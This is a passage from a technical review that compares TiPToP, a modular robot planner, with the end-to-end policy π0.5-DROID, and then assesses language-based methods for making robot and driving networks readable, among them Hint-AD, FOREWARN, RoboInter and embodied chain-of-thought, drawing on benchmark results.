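With TiPToP, a person can read the whole plan before the arm carries it out. TiPToP's *Getting Started* advises new users to run the system without executing the plan and check that the planned motion looks reasonable. If the planner finds no valid plan, the system reports a failure. π0.5-DROID offers nothing similar, because it commits to only about one second of movement at a time.

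The readable goal also limits what people can ask for. In its basic form, TiPToP has only one relation, On(a, b), so it cannot represent "put the apple to the left of the box". Developers can add relations by hand. To make the robot wipe a whiteboard, Shen and colleagues took less than a day to add two, IsEraser and IsCleaned, along with a wiping step and a controller for it.

### The comparison with π0.5-DROID

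Shen and colleagues ran each system for 165 trials across 28 tabletop scenes. They also scored task progress, which gives partial credit for steps such as grasping the right object.

| Type of task | TiPToP: successes | π0.5-DROID: successes | TiPToP: progress | π0.5-DROID: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 84.0% | 79.5% |
| Distractor (other objects in the way or nearby) | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 | 71.6% | 41.1% |
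| Semantic (such as "the largest toy") | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| Multi-step | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 75.2% | 52.2% |
| All | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 | 74.6% | 52.4% |

TiPToP's designers ran eight of the scenes, and its lead over π0.5 was widest there, with 28 successes to 9 in 40 trials. A team at the University of Pennsylvania ran 15 scenes on its own robot, and TiPToP led 42 to 27 in 75 trials. Members of that team co-authored the paper but did not develop the system. A co-author at MIT ran the remaining five scenes in simulation, and TiPToP led 28 to 19 in 50 trials.

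The evidence for TiPToP's lead is stronger on semantic tasks than on multi-step tasks with a real robot. The Pennsylvania team ran all the semantic scenes, so TiPToP's large lead there doesn't depend on its designers' tests. Its lead on real-robot multi-step tasks comes entirely from the designers' own scenes. The Pennsylvania team ran only one such task, putting AirPods in a cup, and π0.5-DROID succeeded three times to TiPToP's one.

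Three of the designers' scenes used crackers and a tray, with increasing distraction. TiPToP succeeded in all 15 trials. π0.5-DROID succeeded in three of five with the crackers alone, three of five with other objects present, and none when it had to choose the peanut butter crackers. This would fit the earlier finding that π0.5 often goes to a familiar object instead of the requested one, but the success counts can't establish that it did so here.

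TiPToP was also usually faster, although its arm stays still while it plans. In successful trials of the simplest cracker scene, TiPToP averaged 14.9 seconds, including seven for perception and planning, while π0.5-DROID averaged 32.2 seconds.

### Where TiPToP lost

π0.5-DROID did better in six of the 28 scenes. The most lopsided was a simulated task, putting a banana in a bin, which it completed in nine of ten trials while TiPToP failed every time. TiPToP's average progress was nevertheless 70%. A trial scored 75% if the arm brought the banana to the bin and 50% if it got only as far as grasping it, so at least eight of the ten trials must have failed at the very last step.

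Shen and colleagues blame the convex hull, which fills in the banana's curve, and give the same explanation for a second banana scene that TiPToP lost. The hull doesn't always cause failure, though. TiPToP put a banana in a box in two of five trials, while π0.5-DROID never did.

TiPToP also failed because it takes no new images after it starts moving. When a cube slips out of the gripper, the arm carries on with the plan as if it were still holding the cube. TiPToP put the red cubes on a plate in one of five trials. π0.5-DROID, which keeps receiving new images and can try again, succeeded in all five. This weakness comes from a design choice and not from readability, because a modular planner can take a new image and replan after every step, which Shen and colleagues call a natural extension.

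### A larger benchmark

MolmoSpaces is an independent benchmark of simulated household tasks. Shen and colleagues ran TiPToP on its nine picking and placing tasks, with 1,000 episodes each. TiPToP's average success rate was 46.1%, the highest of any method not trained on data from the benchmark's simulators. The next best, a VLA called WALL-OSS-0.5, reached 41.3%, and π0.5-DROID reached 13.6%. MolmoBot, a VLA trained on the simulators' data, reached 60.1%.

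TiPToP took exact depth measurements from the simulator, so its depth network could not make mistakes. A real robot would not have this advantage. However, the competing policies could use several camera views, while TiPToP used only one.

WALL-OSS-0.5 beat TiPToP on ordinary picking and placing. TiPToP did best on tasks with more demanding instructions or conditions. It beat even MolmoBot at placing one object next to another, by 38.0% to 28.7%.

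Not every modular system gets results like these. *GeoMind* (2026) tested two others, COPA and MOKA, under the same conditions as the end-to-end policies. Both use a vision-language model to choose a target and then run a scripted movement, and both had low success rates on the paper's spatial tasks.

### Tracing 55 failures

In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues put random objects in random positions on the table and gave TiPToP a suitable instruction. It failed 55 times. They used the logs and visualisations to assign each failure to one part of the system.

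| Part at fault | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 31 | The gripper missed the object or lost hold of it |
| Object shape | 13 | The shape was too large or too small, which led to collisions |
| Vision-language model | 6 | It misidentified an object or put the box in the wrong place |
| Planner | 5 | It found no plan within the time limit |

An engineer can use these counts to estimate roughly how much each repair would help. TiPToP succeeded in 118 of the 173 trials, or 68%. Perfect grasping would have raised that to at most 86%, and perfect shape reconstruction to at most 76%. Shen and colleagues have already added an optional network, RecGen, that reconstructs full shapes, but it takes about ten seconds per object on the graphics card they used.

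The table shows where failures occurred but doesn't fully explain them. Many of the grasping failures began with a position that M2T2 had rated highly, and the log can't show the reason for the rating. The classification of failures also depends partly on how one assigns blame. The table counts a slipped grasp against the grasping stage, but a system that looked again could often have recovered, so one could equally blame the decision to execute the plan without checking the scene again.

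*Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) addresses a related problem in systems that choose a grasp and then plan the rest of the movement. The two stages are so closely coupled that it is often hard to tell which one caused a failure. For example, a firm grip on a hammer's head makes the hammer hard to use, however good the later plan is. Its method therefore trains a model to estimate the probability of each kind of fault.

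### Why π0.5's outputs don't give the same table

Suppose the gripper closes beside a packet of crackers and misses it. With TiPToP, an engineer can check whether the system identified the right packet, whether the recorded shape matches the real one, and whether the arm reached the planned position. If all three are correct, the grasp itself was bad. An engineer can't make these checks from π0.5-DROID's motor commands, because a misread instruction, a misjudged distance and a badly chosen grip could all produce the same commands.

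People can still classify an end-to-end policy's failures by watching what happened. Wang, Li and colleagues did this in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) for a mixed system in simulated kitchens. A readable planner chooses the subtasks, and a single VLA drives the robot and moves its arm. The VLA completed 80% of individual tasks, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 longer tasks.

The researchers classified the 81 failures using video, the planner's history, the robot's state and the simulator's record of every object. For each failed run, they looked for the earliest error from which the robot never recovered. An AI coding agent, Codex, proposed labels in three independent passes, and human reviewers checked them. On a sample of 30 failures, three reviewers all agreed on 26.

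They attributed 17 failures to planning, 21 to navigation and where the robot stopped, and 43 to manipulation. For the planning failures, the history shows which wrong subtask the planner chose. The other two categories describe what the robot did wrong, such as stopping too far from the counter or misaligning its gripper, but not what inside the VLA caused it. The method also required the simulator's object records, which aren't available in a real kitchen.

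An engineer can evidently use this coarser diagnosis to work around a network's faults without knowing their internal cause. Wang and colleagues left the VLA unchanged and added tools around it, including a memory of earlier images and a check on whether the target was within reach. The success rate rose from 19% to 47%.

Shen and colleagues propose a similar combination, using end-to-end policies as individual skills inside TiPToP. The plan would stay readable, but a policy might then handle grasping, the most common point of failure, without recording the target grasp. *DATAFARM* (2026) instead uses TiPToP's planner to help fine-tune VLAs. A VLA can learn to copy the planner's movements this way, but its output would not include the goal or the plan behind them.

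### Three arrangements of the same parts

TiPToP and π0.5-DROID differ in their training data, cameras and vision-language models, as well as in whether their stages are separate. TiPToP also observes the scene once, while π0.5-DROID observes it continually. Any of these differences could explain TiPToP's lead. To isolate the effect of structure, researchers have to rearrange one system and keep its parts the same.

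Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboInter*, came close to this. They labelled more than 230,000 robot recordings with intermediate steps such as the current subtask, boxes around the object and the gripper, the place to grasp, and the gripper's path across the image. They trained a vision-language model, the planner, to produce these labels. A second part, the executor, turns images and instructions into movements. If s stands for the labels, the three arrangements are:

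- **Implicit.** The executor starts from the planner's trained weights and outputs only the action, a = π(o, l).
- **Explicit.** One network learns to write out s and to produce a as well.
- **Modular.** Two separate networks compute s = g(o, l) and a = c(o, l, s). The executor trains on correct labels and receives the planner's predictions when it runs.

All three use the same type of vision-language model and action module, and the same source of labels. A baseline version has no planner training.

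The open-loop score below is the share of moments when the predicted movement was within a set distance of the recorded one, averaged over four such distances. The success rates come from a real arm performing four tasks, such as stacking cups and folding towels, with 60 trials for each rate. The changed conditions included new objects, positions and backgrounds.

| Arrangement | Open-loop score | Success, familiar conditions | Success, changed conditions | Time per prediction on the robot |
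|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.309 | 65.0% | 38.3% | 0.13 s |
| Implicit | 0.322 | 76.7% | 58.3% | 0.13 s |
| Explicit | 0.334 | 68.3% | 60.0% | 0.39 s |
| Modular | 0.354 | 71.7% | 60.0% | 0.14 s |

The modular arrangement was best in the open-loop test on recordings, but the implicit one was best on the real robot in familiar conditions. Li and colleagues suggest that the open-loop test resembles the changed conditions, since its recordings were not part of the training data. But in changed conditions, the two readable arrangements beat the implicit one by only one success in 60 trials. In familiar conditions, the implicit arrangement led the modular one by three successes and the explicit one by five. Chance could easily account for all of these differences on the real robot.

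The implicit arrangement beat the baseline by a much larger margin, with 12 more successes in changed conditions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning about objects, grasps and paths during training, whether or not the robot writes them out afterwards. PARA-Drive's planner similarly benefited from training alongside readable modules, even though it could drive without them.

**Does the executor use the labels?** The modular version's interface is less strict than TiPToP's because its executor also receives the camera images and could ignore the labels, s. Li and colleagues' open-loop tests in effect intervene on s by using labels from different sources. The score was 0.354 with labels from their trained planner, 0.310 (about the same as the baseline) with labels from an ordinary vision-language model, and 0.386 with the correct labels. The actions therefore depend on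 s, and a modular robot's performance depends on the quality of the labels it receives.

The labels that are easiest to read helped least. Giving the executor the correct subtask and skill names raised the baseline score only from 0.309 to 0.316. Adding boxes and grasp locations raised it to 0.344, and adding the gripper's path raised it to 0.386. The correct path partly reveals the answer, because it comes from the same recorded movement that the executor has to predict. Even so, someone who reads only a subtask name such as "pick up the cup" sees the part of s that influenced the action least.

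Writing out the labels slows down the explicit and modular versions. Without shortcuts, they needed more than two seconds per prediction, about 17 times as long as the implicit version. On the robot, Li and colleagues let the explicit version reuse slowly changing labels for 30 control steps, and ran the modular version's planner and executor at different rates. With either shortcut, the labels on an operator's screen may be out of date.

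The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of structure. The modular version has two networks of three billion weights each, while the others have one. For the real tasks, the explicit and modular versions also trained on an equal mix of new demonstrations and the large labelled dataset, while the implicit version was fine-tuned on the new demonstrations. The wider training could explain why the explicit and modular versions lost less in changed conditions. A further experiment could remove these two known differences, whereas TiPToP and π0.5-DROID differ in many more ways.

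*RoboInter1.5*, released in July 2026, repeats the three-way comparison with the same numbers and adds a world model, a network that predicts future images of the scene. The network predicted these images more accurately when guided by drawings of the gripper's path and points on the object than when given the robot's motor commands. The predicted images improved the robot's own actions only slightly. At one tolerance, the share of accurate movements rose from 35.7% to 36.0% when the executor received the predicted images, and to 36.4% when it received the true future images.

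## Hidden states tied to language

RoboInter's executor moved only slightly better when given the correct name of its current subtask. Other researchers connect language more closely to what a network computes, either by training a language model to describe the network's hidden states or by using sentences to shape those states during training. Some want people to see what the network is doing, while others mainly want it to handle tasks that its training data did not cover.

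### Hint-AD's descriptions of a driving network

Suppose a car brakes for a stopped truck, and its screen displays "Slowing down because a truck is blocking the lane". A language model could have written this from the camera images, without access to what the driving network had detected or planned. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) call such text declarative in *Hint-AD*. It may describe the road correctly, but it would read the same if the network had missed the truck and braked for another reason. They call text aligned if the language model also receives the driving network's intermediate outputs.

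Their system, Hint-AD, attaches a language model to a finished driving network, either UniAD or the similar VAD. With UniAD, it produces text in four steps:

1. For each detected road user, a small network merges UniAD's tracking query with its motion-forecasting query. Attention layers then condense the merged queries into five tokens, however many road users there are.
2. Another network shrinks the bird's-eye-view grid from 200 × 200 cells to 3 × 3.
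3. The coordinates of the planned path become tokens as well, and so does UniAD's query for the car itself.
4. Llama 2, a pretrained language model with seven billion weights, receives all these tokens along with a question, and writes an answer.

Ding and colleagues froze the driving network, UniAD, and the language model, and trained only the 87 million weights that connect them. The answers to some training questions come from UniAD itself, such as how many cars it has detected, a given object's position and speed, and the points on its planned path. If UniAD detects three cars when there are four, the correct answer is three. An inspector needs such answers because a description of the network should include its mistakes.

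Ding and colleagues compared the numbers in the text with the driving network's own outputs to see whether they matched. The table gives the average mismatch, presumably in metres for positions and metres per second for speeds. For object counts, it gives the root-mean-square error for each type of object.

| Quantity in the text | Hint-AD, aligned | Hint-AD, declarative | Best of four other declarative systems |
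|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 2.36 | 5.82 | 4.69 |
| Position of an object | 1.22 | 10.01 | 11.60 |
| Speed of an object | 0.51 | 1.98 | 2.17 |
| Planned position two seconds ahead | 2.98 | 10.12 | 10.60 |

The aligned text is much closer on every measure. Ding and colleagues credit both the connecting layers and the questions about the network's outputs, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Access to the states alone evidently doesn't ensure a match, since TOD³Cap, one of the other declarative systems, also received UniAD's tracking queries and its positions were still 12.13 metres off.

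Even the aligned text is a poor substitute for a drawing of the path. The language model received the planned coordinates as input and could have copied them exactly, but its answers were about three metres off. UniAD's paths usually differ from a human driver's by only about one metre.

Ding and colleagues argue that a passenger can see what the car is doing from a drawn path and can learn why from language. None of the four measures tests the reasons given. Hint-AD was trained to give reasons using Nu-X, a set of explanations that people wrote for 34,000 moments in the nuScenes recordings. Humans drove the cars in those recordings, so the explanations are annotators' guesses about the drivers' reasons. In one scene, the annotator wrote that the car was slowing to get around a parked truck. Hint-AD's explanation was that the car had stopped to keep a safe distance, and a declarative system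 gave a red light as the reason. Only an intervention, such as editing the truck out of the images, could show which of these affected UniAD's plan.

The tests with parts removed also suggest that Hint-AD's explanations of what the car does depend little on UniAD's states. Ding and colleagues scored these explanations with CIDEr, which measures how closely a text's wording matches human captions. Hint-AD scored 21.7 with all of UniAD's states, 18.6 with only the grid, and 22.3 with everything except the motion queries. GPT-4o, which saw camera images and six examples but nothing from UniAD, scored 19.0. Hint-AD's descriptions of individual objects that UniAD detected depended much more on UniAD's states. Without the tracking queries, their score fell from 342.6 to 120.3.

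### FOREWARN's choice between described outcomes

Hint-AD's text can't affect the driving, whereas in FOREWARN a robot arm's choice of movement depends on the text. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, designed FOREWARN for policies that have learned several ways to do a task but often pick an unsuitable one. For example, they trained a policy on 50 demonstrations of picking up a cup by the handle and 50 of picking it up by the rim. Both grips work, but a guest who has asked for water would prefer the handle, because the rim grip puts a finger inside the cup.

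FOREWARN leaves the policy unchanged and adds a way to choose between its proposals:

1. The policy proposes 100 movement plans, each about four seconds long, and a clustering method reduces them to six.
2. A world model, trained on about 300 recorded runs per task, predicts the hidden states that would follow each plan.
3. A single linear layer turns these predicted states into tokens for Llama 3.2, a vision-language model with 11 billion weights. The model writes a sentence about the outcome, for example that the gripper holds the cup by its handle.
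4. The same model then receives the six sentences and a description of the task, and picks a plan.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for the third step on sentences that people had written about recorded runs, including failed ones. With o for the current observation, aᵢ for a plan, l for the task description and nᵢ for a sentence, the procedure is

nᵢ = T(f(e(o), aᵢ)), choice = V(n₁, …, n₆, l)

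where e computes the current hidden state, f is the world model's prediction, T writes the sentence and V picks the plan. V receives no images and no hidden states, so the text is a strict interface, like the plan in a modular planner. Like CW-Net's concepts, however, the sentences explain only the choice between candidates. They don't explain why the policy proposed those six plans, or why the world model predicted a certain outcome.

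On held-out runs, a human judge found that 87% of the sentences matched the real outcome for the cup and 75% for a bag of crisps. Wu and colleagues attribute most of FOREWARN's failures to the world model's predictions, but replacing those predictions with hidden states from the real outcome raised the figures only to 92% and 77%. A version of Llama trained on the same sentences, but given the current image and the plan's raw numbers with no world model, scored 37% and 36%. GPT-4o scored 61% and 43% when given camera images of the real outcome.

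Wu and colleagues then measured how often the robot completed three tasks in the way the user wanted. They repeated the test with new task descriptions that changed which grasp was best. The cup's handle was now covered in oil, the bag needed a secure grip instead of a gentle one, and the fork needed maximum contact with the gripper instead of clean tines.

| Version | Original description: cup | Bag | Fork | New description: cup | Bag | Fork |
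|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Llama picks from predicted states, no sentences | 80% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Small classifier on predicted states | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Sentences without a world model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Wu and colleagues report 20 trials for each success rate, but their error margins fit ten trials, and every rate is a multiple of 10%. If each rate comes from ten trials, FOREWARN succeeded 22 times out of 30 with the original descriptions, as often as the small classifier, so the sentences brought no advantage on familiar tasks. With the new descriptions, FOREWARN succeeded 21 times, the version without sentences ten times, and the classifier three times.

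The classifier could not adjust to the new descriptions because it does not receive a description as input. It kept applying the standard of success it had learned under the original description. In a separate test, where each version had to predict whether a plan for the cup would succeed, its accuracy fell from 90% to 10%, as one would expect from a good classifier when the right answers are reversed.

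The version without sentences is a fairer comparison because it combines the same world model with the same language model. But its training labels apparently came from the original descriptions as well, so training would have done little to make it use the wording. The results are good evidence that putting outcomes into words lets a language model apply general knowledge, such as that oily handles are slippery, but they don't establish that full sentences are necessary. A classifier that labelled each outcome "handle" or "rim" and passed the label to a language model might do equally well.

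FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose a plan, and it can only choose from those the policy proposes. If all six are bad, an operator can see this from the sentences, but the robot will still carry one out unless somebody adds a check.

### Language that decides what a policy sees

Language can also help by removing information from a policy's input. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to decide which objects to include. A demonstration of a robot fetching an orange doesn't show whether the user wants that orange, any fruit or any object on the table. The instruction "bring me a fruit" resolves the ambiguity, provided that some part of the system can identify which objects are fruits.

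Their method first turns the scene into a list of named objects. GPT-4 then answers yes or no for each type of object and each colour, depending on whether it is relevant to the instruction. Finally, an image editor produces a mask in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all others are 0, and the policy learns from the mask:

s = f(o, l), a = π(s)

The policy never receives the instruction itself. An object that GPT-4 has rejected can't affect the action, just as a zero in de Haan and colleagues' mask rules out a factor such as the brake light. An engineer can read and edit the list of selected objects before the robot moves, but the list doesn't show how the policy uses the remaining pixels.

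Peng and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 13 picking, rotating and sweeping tasks, with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. They trained each policy on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested it in 20 new scenes. Policies that used the mask needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary behaviour cloning, even when behaviour cloning was given an outline of every object or added noise to make it more robust. They also performed better with unfamiliar colours, extra objects, and instructions such as "bring me a fruit" when the training instructions had named only tomatoes and apples.

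It is less clear how much of this comes from language. When 18 people chose the relevant objects by hand, the resulting policies did about as well as those based on GPT-4's choices, so the improvement seems to come from hiding irrelevant objects, and the language model mainly saves people the time of listing them. A version that gave the policy the names of the relevant objects as text instead of a mask was less robust. The simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects, but on a real Spot robot, which learned each of two tasks from one demonstration, most failures came from errors in naming objects.

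*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) extends the idea to corrections that users make while the robot is operating. The robot scores each possible movement τ as θ · Φ(τ), where Φ is a list of named features, such as the distance to a laptop, and θ holds their weights. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a laptop feature to the list, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove a feature for a bowl that no longer matters. The robot chooses the movement with the highest score, so the list and weights are the actual basis for its choice. The method earned higher rewards than alternatives that could only add or only remove features. Those alternatives also used language corrections, so the comparison tests ways of editing the list, not whether language helps.

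### Matching human movements to robot movements

*SALA* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses language to help robots learn from videos of people. Such videos are cheap to record but contain no motor commands. One substitute for these commands is a latent action, a compact code for what changes between two video frames. An encoder produces the code from both frames, and a decoder has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code. A robot policy can then learn to predict these codes from videos of both people and robots.

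Reconstruction alone puts no pressure on the codes to mean the same thing for people and robots. Two clips filmed in the same kitchen may get similar codes even if one shows grasping and the other pouring. SALA therefore uses short descriptions of each clip's action, such as "grasp the cup". For a human clip i, it converts the similarity between its description and those of the robot clips into a set of shares Pᵢ that add up to 1. It does the same with the similarity between codes, which gives Qᵢ, and training reduces

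−Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ

which is smallest when the two sets of shares are equal. Suppose a person grasps a cup, and the only robot clips show "grasp the bottle" and "place the cup". If the descriptions give shares of 0.7 and 0.3 while the codes give 0.5 and 0.5, training moves the human code towards the robot's grasp. This term leaves the robot codes where they are, because another part of the training requires them to contain enough information to rebuild the robot's motor commands.

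Jin and colleagues tested the effect of the language term by training SALA with and without it, changing nothing else, on 50 simulated tasks from RoboTwin 2.0. They used 2,500 complete recordings from the robot being tested and 27,000 videos from another type of robot arm, which stood in for people. With the language term, success rose from 75.5% to 80.2% in plain scenes and from 36.8% to 48.6% in scenes with random changes in appearance. Each figure covers 5,000 attempts, so luck in individual attempts can't explain the difference. π0.5, which learned only from the tested robot's recordings after its own large-scale pretraining, reached 46.6% in the changed scenes, better than SALA without the language term but worse than SALA with it.

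The codes changed as expected. For pairs of actions filmed in both kinds of scene, the median share of variation explained by the action rose from 0.41 to 0.67, and the scene's share fell from 0.14 to 0.04. Searching for robot clips with codes similar to a human clip also gave more sensible results. For a clip of a person sweeping a floor, the search returned a robot sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

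This organises the codes better but doesn't make them as readable as a bounding box. SALA doesn't use the descriptions after training its encoder, so an operator sees no text when the robot moves. Researchers could test what a code represents by finding the recorded clips it resembles, or by changing the code the policy predicts and checking whether the arm moves differently. Jin and colleagues report the first kind of test but not the second.

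SALA was also tested on a real two-handed robot, after training with up to 2,678 hours of human video. It succeeded in 58 of 80 trials across four tasks, such as pouring and assembling gears, compared with 22 for a model of the same design without latent actions. That model couldn't learn from the human videos, so the gap reflects the extra data and the latent action codes as well as the language.

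### Matching words to moments

A robot may need to distinguish instructions that differ by one number but require different movements, such as "Push the object 3 cm left and 10 cm forward" and the same sentence with 5 cm left. *Text-to-3D Policy* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases with policies that receive the scene as a 3D point cloud.

A preliminary test gave a result similar to the earlier finding that robots follow the scene more than the instruction. In a simulated reaching task, the policy succeeded 54.7% of the time when it could see the target and read its position, 55.0% when it could only see the target, and 12.7% when it could only read the position. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the target from view in their main tests, so that the policy could get the target's position only from language.

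The usual way to connect instructions with movements compresses each instruction into one list of numbers and each demonstration into another. Training makes the lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for the rest. Yang and colleagues call this global alignment and argue that it blurs small differences, because one changed number hardly affects a summary of the whole sentence. Their method, T3DP, adds a comparison between parts. If zᵢ represents the robot's state or action at one moment and eⱼ represents one word, it computes

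score = average over i of [max over j of cos(zᵢ, eⱼ)]

with a smooth version of the maximum. It then does the same in the other direction, finding the best moment for each word. The policy still receives a single averaged list for the instruction, so the comparison of words with moments shapes that list only during training.

For each type of task, Yang and colleagues trained on one demonstration for each of 20 specifications, such as particular distances, and tested on 20 other specifications. Their global baseline uses the same data, policy design and starting weights as T3DP, and lacks only the comparison between parts.

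| Test | Global alignment | T3DP |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simulation, 5 types of task) | 36.1% | 50.3% |
| ManiSkill (simulation, 5 types of task) | 40.7% | 54.2% |
| RoboTwin (simulation, 5 types of task) | 30.8% | 41.8% |
| Real robot (2 types of task, 40 trials) | 47.5% | 65.0% |

T3DP did better on all 15 types of simulated task, averaged over three training runs. The real-robot result, 26 successes against 19, could be chance. On Meta-World, a policy with no instruction succeeded 16.2% of the time, and one with an ordinary pretrained language encoder only 19.1%. It seems that most policies can't make much use of an instruction until training has connected it to movement.

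T3DP's lead on Meta-World shrank from 14.2 to 7.2 percentage points when the number of training specifications rose from 20 to 40. When one policy learned all five types of task together, T3DP led by 5.2 points on average, but it scored lower on picking and placing (42.7% against 53.0%) and very slightly lower on reaching. All the instructions followed fixed templates, so the tests are weak evidence of how well T3DP would handle ordinary speech.

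Yang and colleagues also examined what information the numbers representing the instruction contain. They held the robot's state fixed, changed only the instruction, and trained a small network to predict the expert's action. With T3DP's numbers, the network's error was 14.7% lower than with global alignment on pushing and 13.0% lower on reaching. Most of the improvement on reaching came from global alignment, which cut the error from 0.257 with no instruction to 0.142, while T3DP lowered it further to 0.124. They treat this as diagnostic evidence only, because there were few held-out specifications.

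Like any probe, this test alone can't show that the policy uses the information it detects. The global baseline and T3DP differ only in how training shaped their representation of the instruction, so the difference in their success rates means the policy must be using some of what changed.

### A description without a guarantee

A network can also learn to produce a description and a movement together. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained PaliGemma, which is also part of π0.5, to do this for a robot arm that pushes blocks around a table. The model outputs a short sentence about the next step and tokens for the arm's movement. They warn that nothing guarantees that the description matches the executed motion. Training compares the sentence with a human caption and the movement with an expert's, but never compares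 the two outputs with each other. If the sentence described pushing the red block while the arm moved towards the blue one, training would count each wrong output as an error, but not the mismatch itself.

The order of the sentence and the movement also matters because the model, like OpenVLA, produces one token at a time. The sentence can influence the movement only if it comes first, and even then it might not. The same difficulty arises with robots that write out their reasoning before acting.

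Wulff and colleagues conclude that producing both movements and sentences often improves both. But in six comparisons between a model that produced only movements and one that also produced sentences, the movement error fell in three and rose slightly in three. The largest improvement, from 0.0023 to 0.0020, came after extra training on questions about robot scenes. None of the models imitated the expert well. The cosine similarity between the predicted and correct directions of movement was at most 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against a benefit to performance, although its warning doesn't depend on these numbers.

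### Transparency and generalisation compared

Researchers sometimes present language as a way to get transparency and generalisation together, but most of these studies measured only one of them directly.

| Study | Was transparency measured? | Was generalisation measured? | Does a comparison isolate the language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues (Hint-AD) | Yes, text against the network's outputs | No | Partly; the declarative version changes several things |
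| Wu and colleagues (FOREWARN) | Yes, text against real outcomes | Yes, new task descriptions | Mostly; one version omits the sentences |
| Peng and colleagues | No | Yes, new colours, objects and wording | Partly; human choices did about as well |
| Jin and colleagues (SALA) | Indirectly, through the grouping of codes | Yes, changed scenes | Yes, in simulation |
| Yang and colleagues (T3DP) | Indirectly, through a probe | Yes, new distances and positions | Yes, for both the alignment and its detail |
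| Wulff and colleagues | Partly, text against human captions | No | Yes, but with mixed results |

SALA and T3DP have the cleanest evidence that language helps a robot generalise, but neither produces anything for an operator to read. Hint-AD produces the most text but can't improve the driving, because its driving network is frozen. Improved performance is therefore poor evidence that a method gives operators more to read, and vice versa.

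FOREWARN offers the best evidence that the two can be connected. The version without a world model also chose between plans by reading six sentences, but only about 37% of its sentences were correct. On the new task descriptions, it succeeded in about a third of trials, no better than the policy alone, while FOREWARN succeeded in 70%. Since the choice depended only on the sentences and the task description, FOREWARN's advantage must have come from its more accurate sentences.

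## Robots and cars that write out their reasoning before acting

Some robot and driving models go further than describing their next step, and write out their reasoning before every action. Their text is a chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a language model writes before its answer. With t for the text, the design is

t = π(o, l), a = π(o, l, t)

In a strict modular planner, the controller receives only the plan. A network that writes out its reasoning still has the images and the instruction when it chooses the action, so the text may determine the action, influence it slightly or make no difference.

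### A robot arm that writes a plan

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write six things before each action:

1. the task, reworded
2. a plan for the whole task
3. the current subtask, with a short reason
4. the next movement, such as "move left", with a short reason
5. the gripper's position in the image
6. the name and bounding box of each object

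For example, when the gripper already held a carrot and had to take it to a red bowl, the subtask was to move to the bowl, and the movement was "move right" because the bowl was on the right.

Software generated all the training texts. An object detector supplied the boxes, and a program worked out each movement phrase from the robot's recorded motion over the next four steps. Google's Gemini model then wrote a plan and reasons that fit them. The reasons are therefore guesses made after the fact, like the annotators' explanations used to train Hint-AD.

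On a real robot arm, the new model succeeded in 66% of trials from a familiar camera position, compared with 44% for OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations. From an unfamiliar position, the figures were 64% and 30%. A version that wrote only about subtasks reached 48% from both positions, so the text about positions and movements accounted for much of the gain.

The text also helped diagnose failures. In one trial, the arm was told to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer, which the text had labelled as the screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another, though they found that text and action often matched closely.

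People could also correct the text. On three of the hardest tasks, where the model had succeeded 32% of the time, a person could interrupt once per trial with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the model's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot used the new text for the next five steps. Success rose by 48 percentage points, to about 80%. OpenVLA improved less when ChatGPT added the remark to its instruction.

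This is good evidence that the text can steer the arm, but weaker evidence that it normally does, because the person also supplied correct information that the model lacked. A stricter test would be to insert a wrong plan into a trial that was going well and check whether the arm followed it.

Writing out the reasoning slows the robot down, because OpenVLA produces 7 tokens per action and the reasoning version produces about 350. Zawalski and colleagues therefore kept the higher-level text fixed for five steps at a time, which made the robot 24% faster with no loss of success in 25 trials. The text can then be out of date, as in RoboInter.

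### A world model made of sentences

The Vision Language World Model (VLWM) uses text to predict what actions will do. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, trained it at Meta on about 180,000 instructional and first-person videos. One set of models captioned the videos, and a language model condensed the captions into goals, actions and changes of state. VLWM learned to produce these from the start of a video. This is its prediction for the goal of cooking tomato and eggs, with the sentences shortened:

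| Action | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Preheat the skillet | The skillet goes from cold to hot |
| Crack and whisk the eggs | Whole eggs become a liquid |
| Salt the eggs | The eggs are seasoned |
| Cook the eggs | The liquid becomes partly cooked curds |
| Take the eggs out | The eggs are on a plate and the pan is free |
| Cook the tomatoes | The tomatoes go from raw to cooked |
| Put the eggs back | Eggs and tomatoes become one mixture |
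| Add salt and pepper | The dish is seasoned and ready to serve |
| Move the dish to a serving plate | The dish goes from the pan to the plate |
| Present the dish | The dish goes from the pan to the plate |

A reader can check this sequence without special tools and see that the last two steps both move the same food out of the pan.

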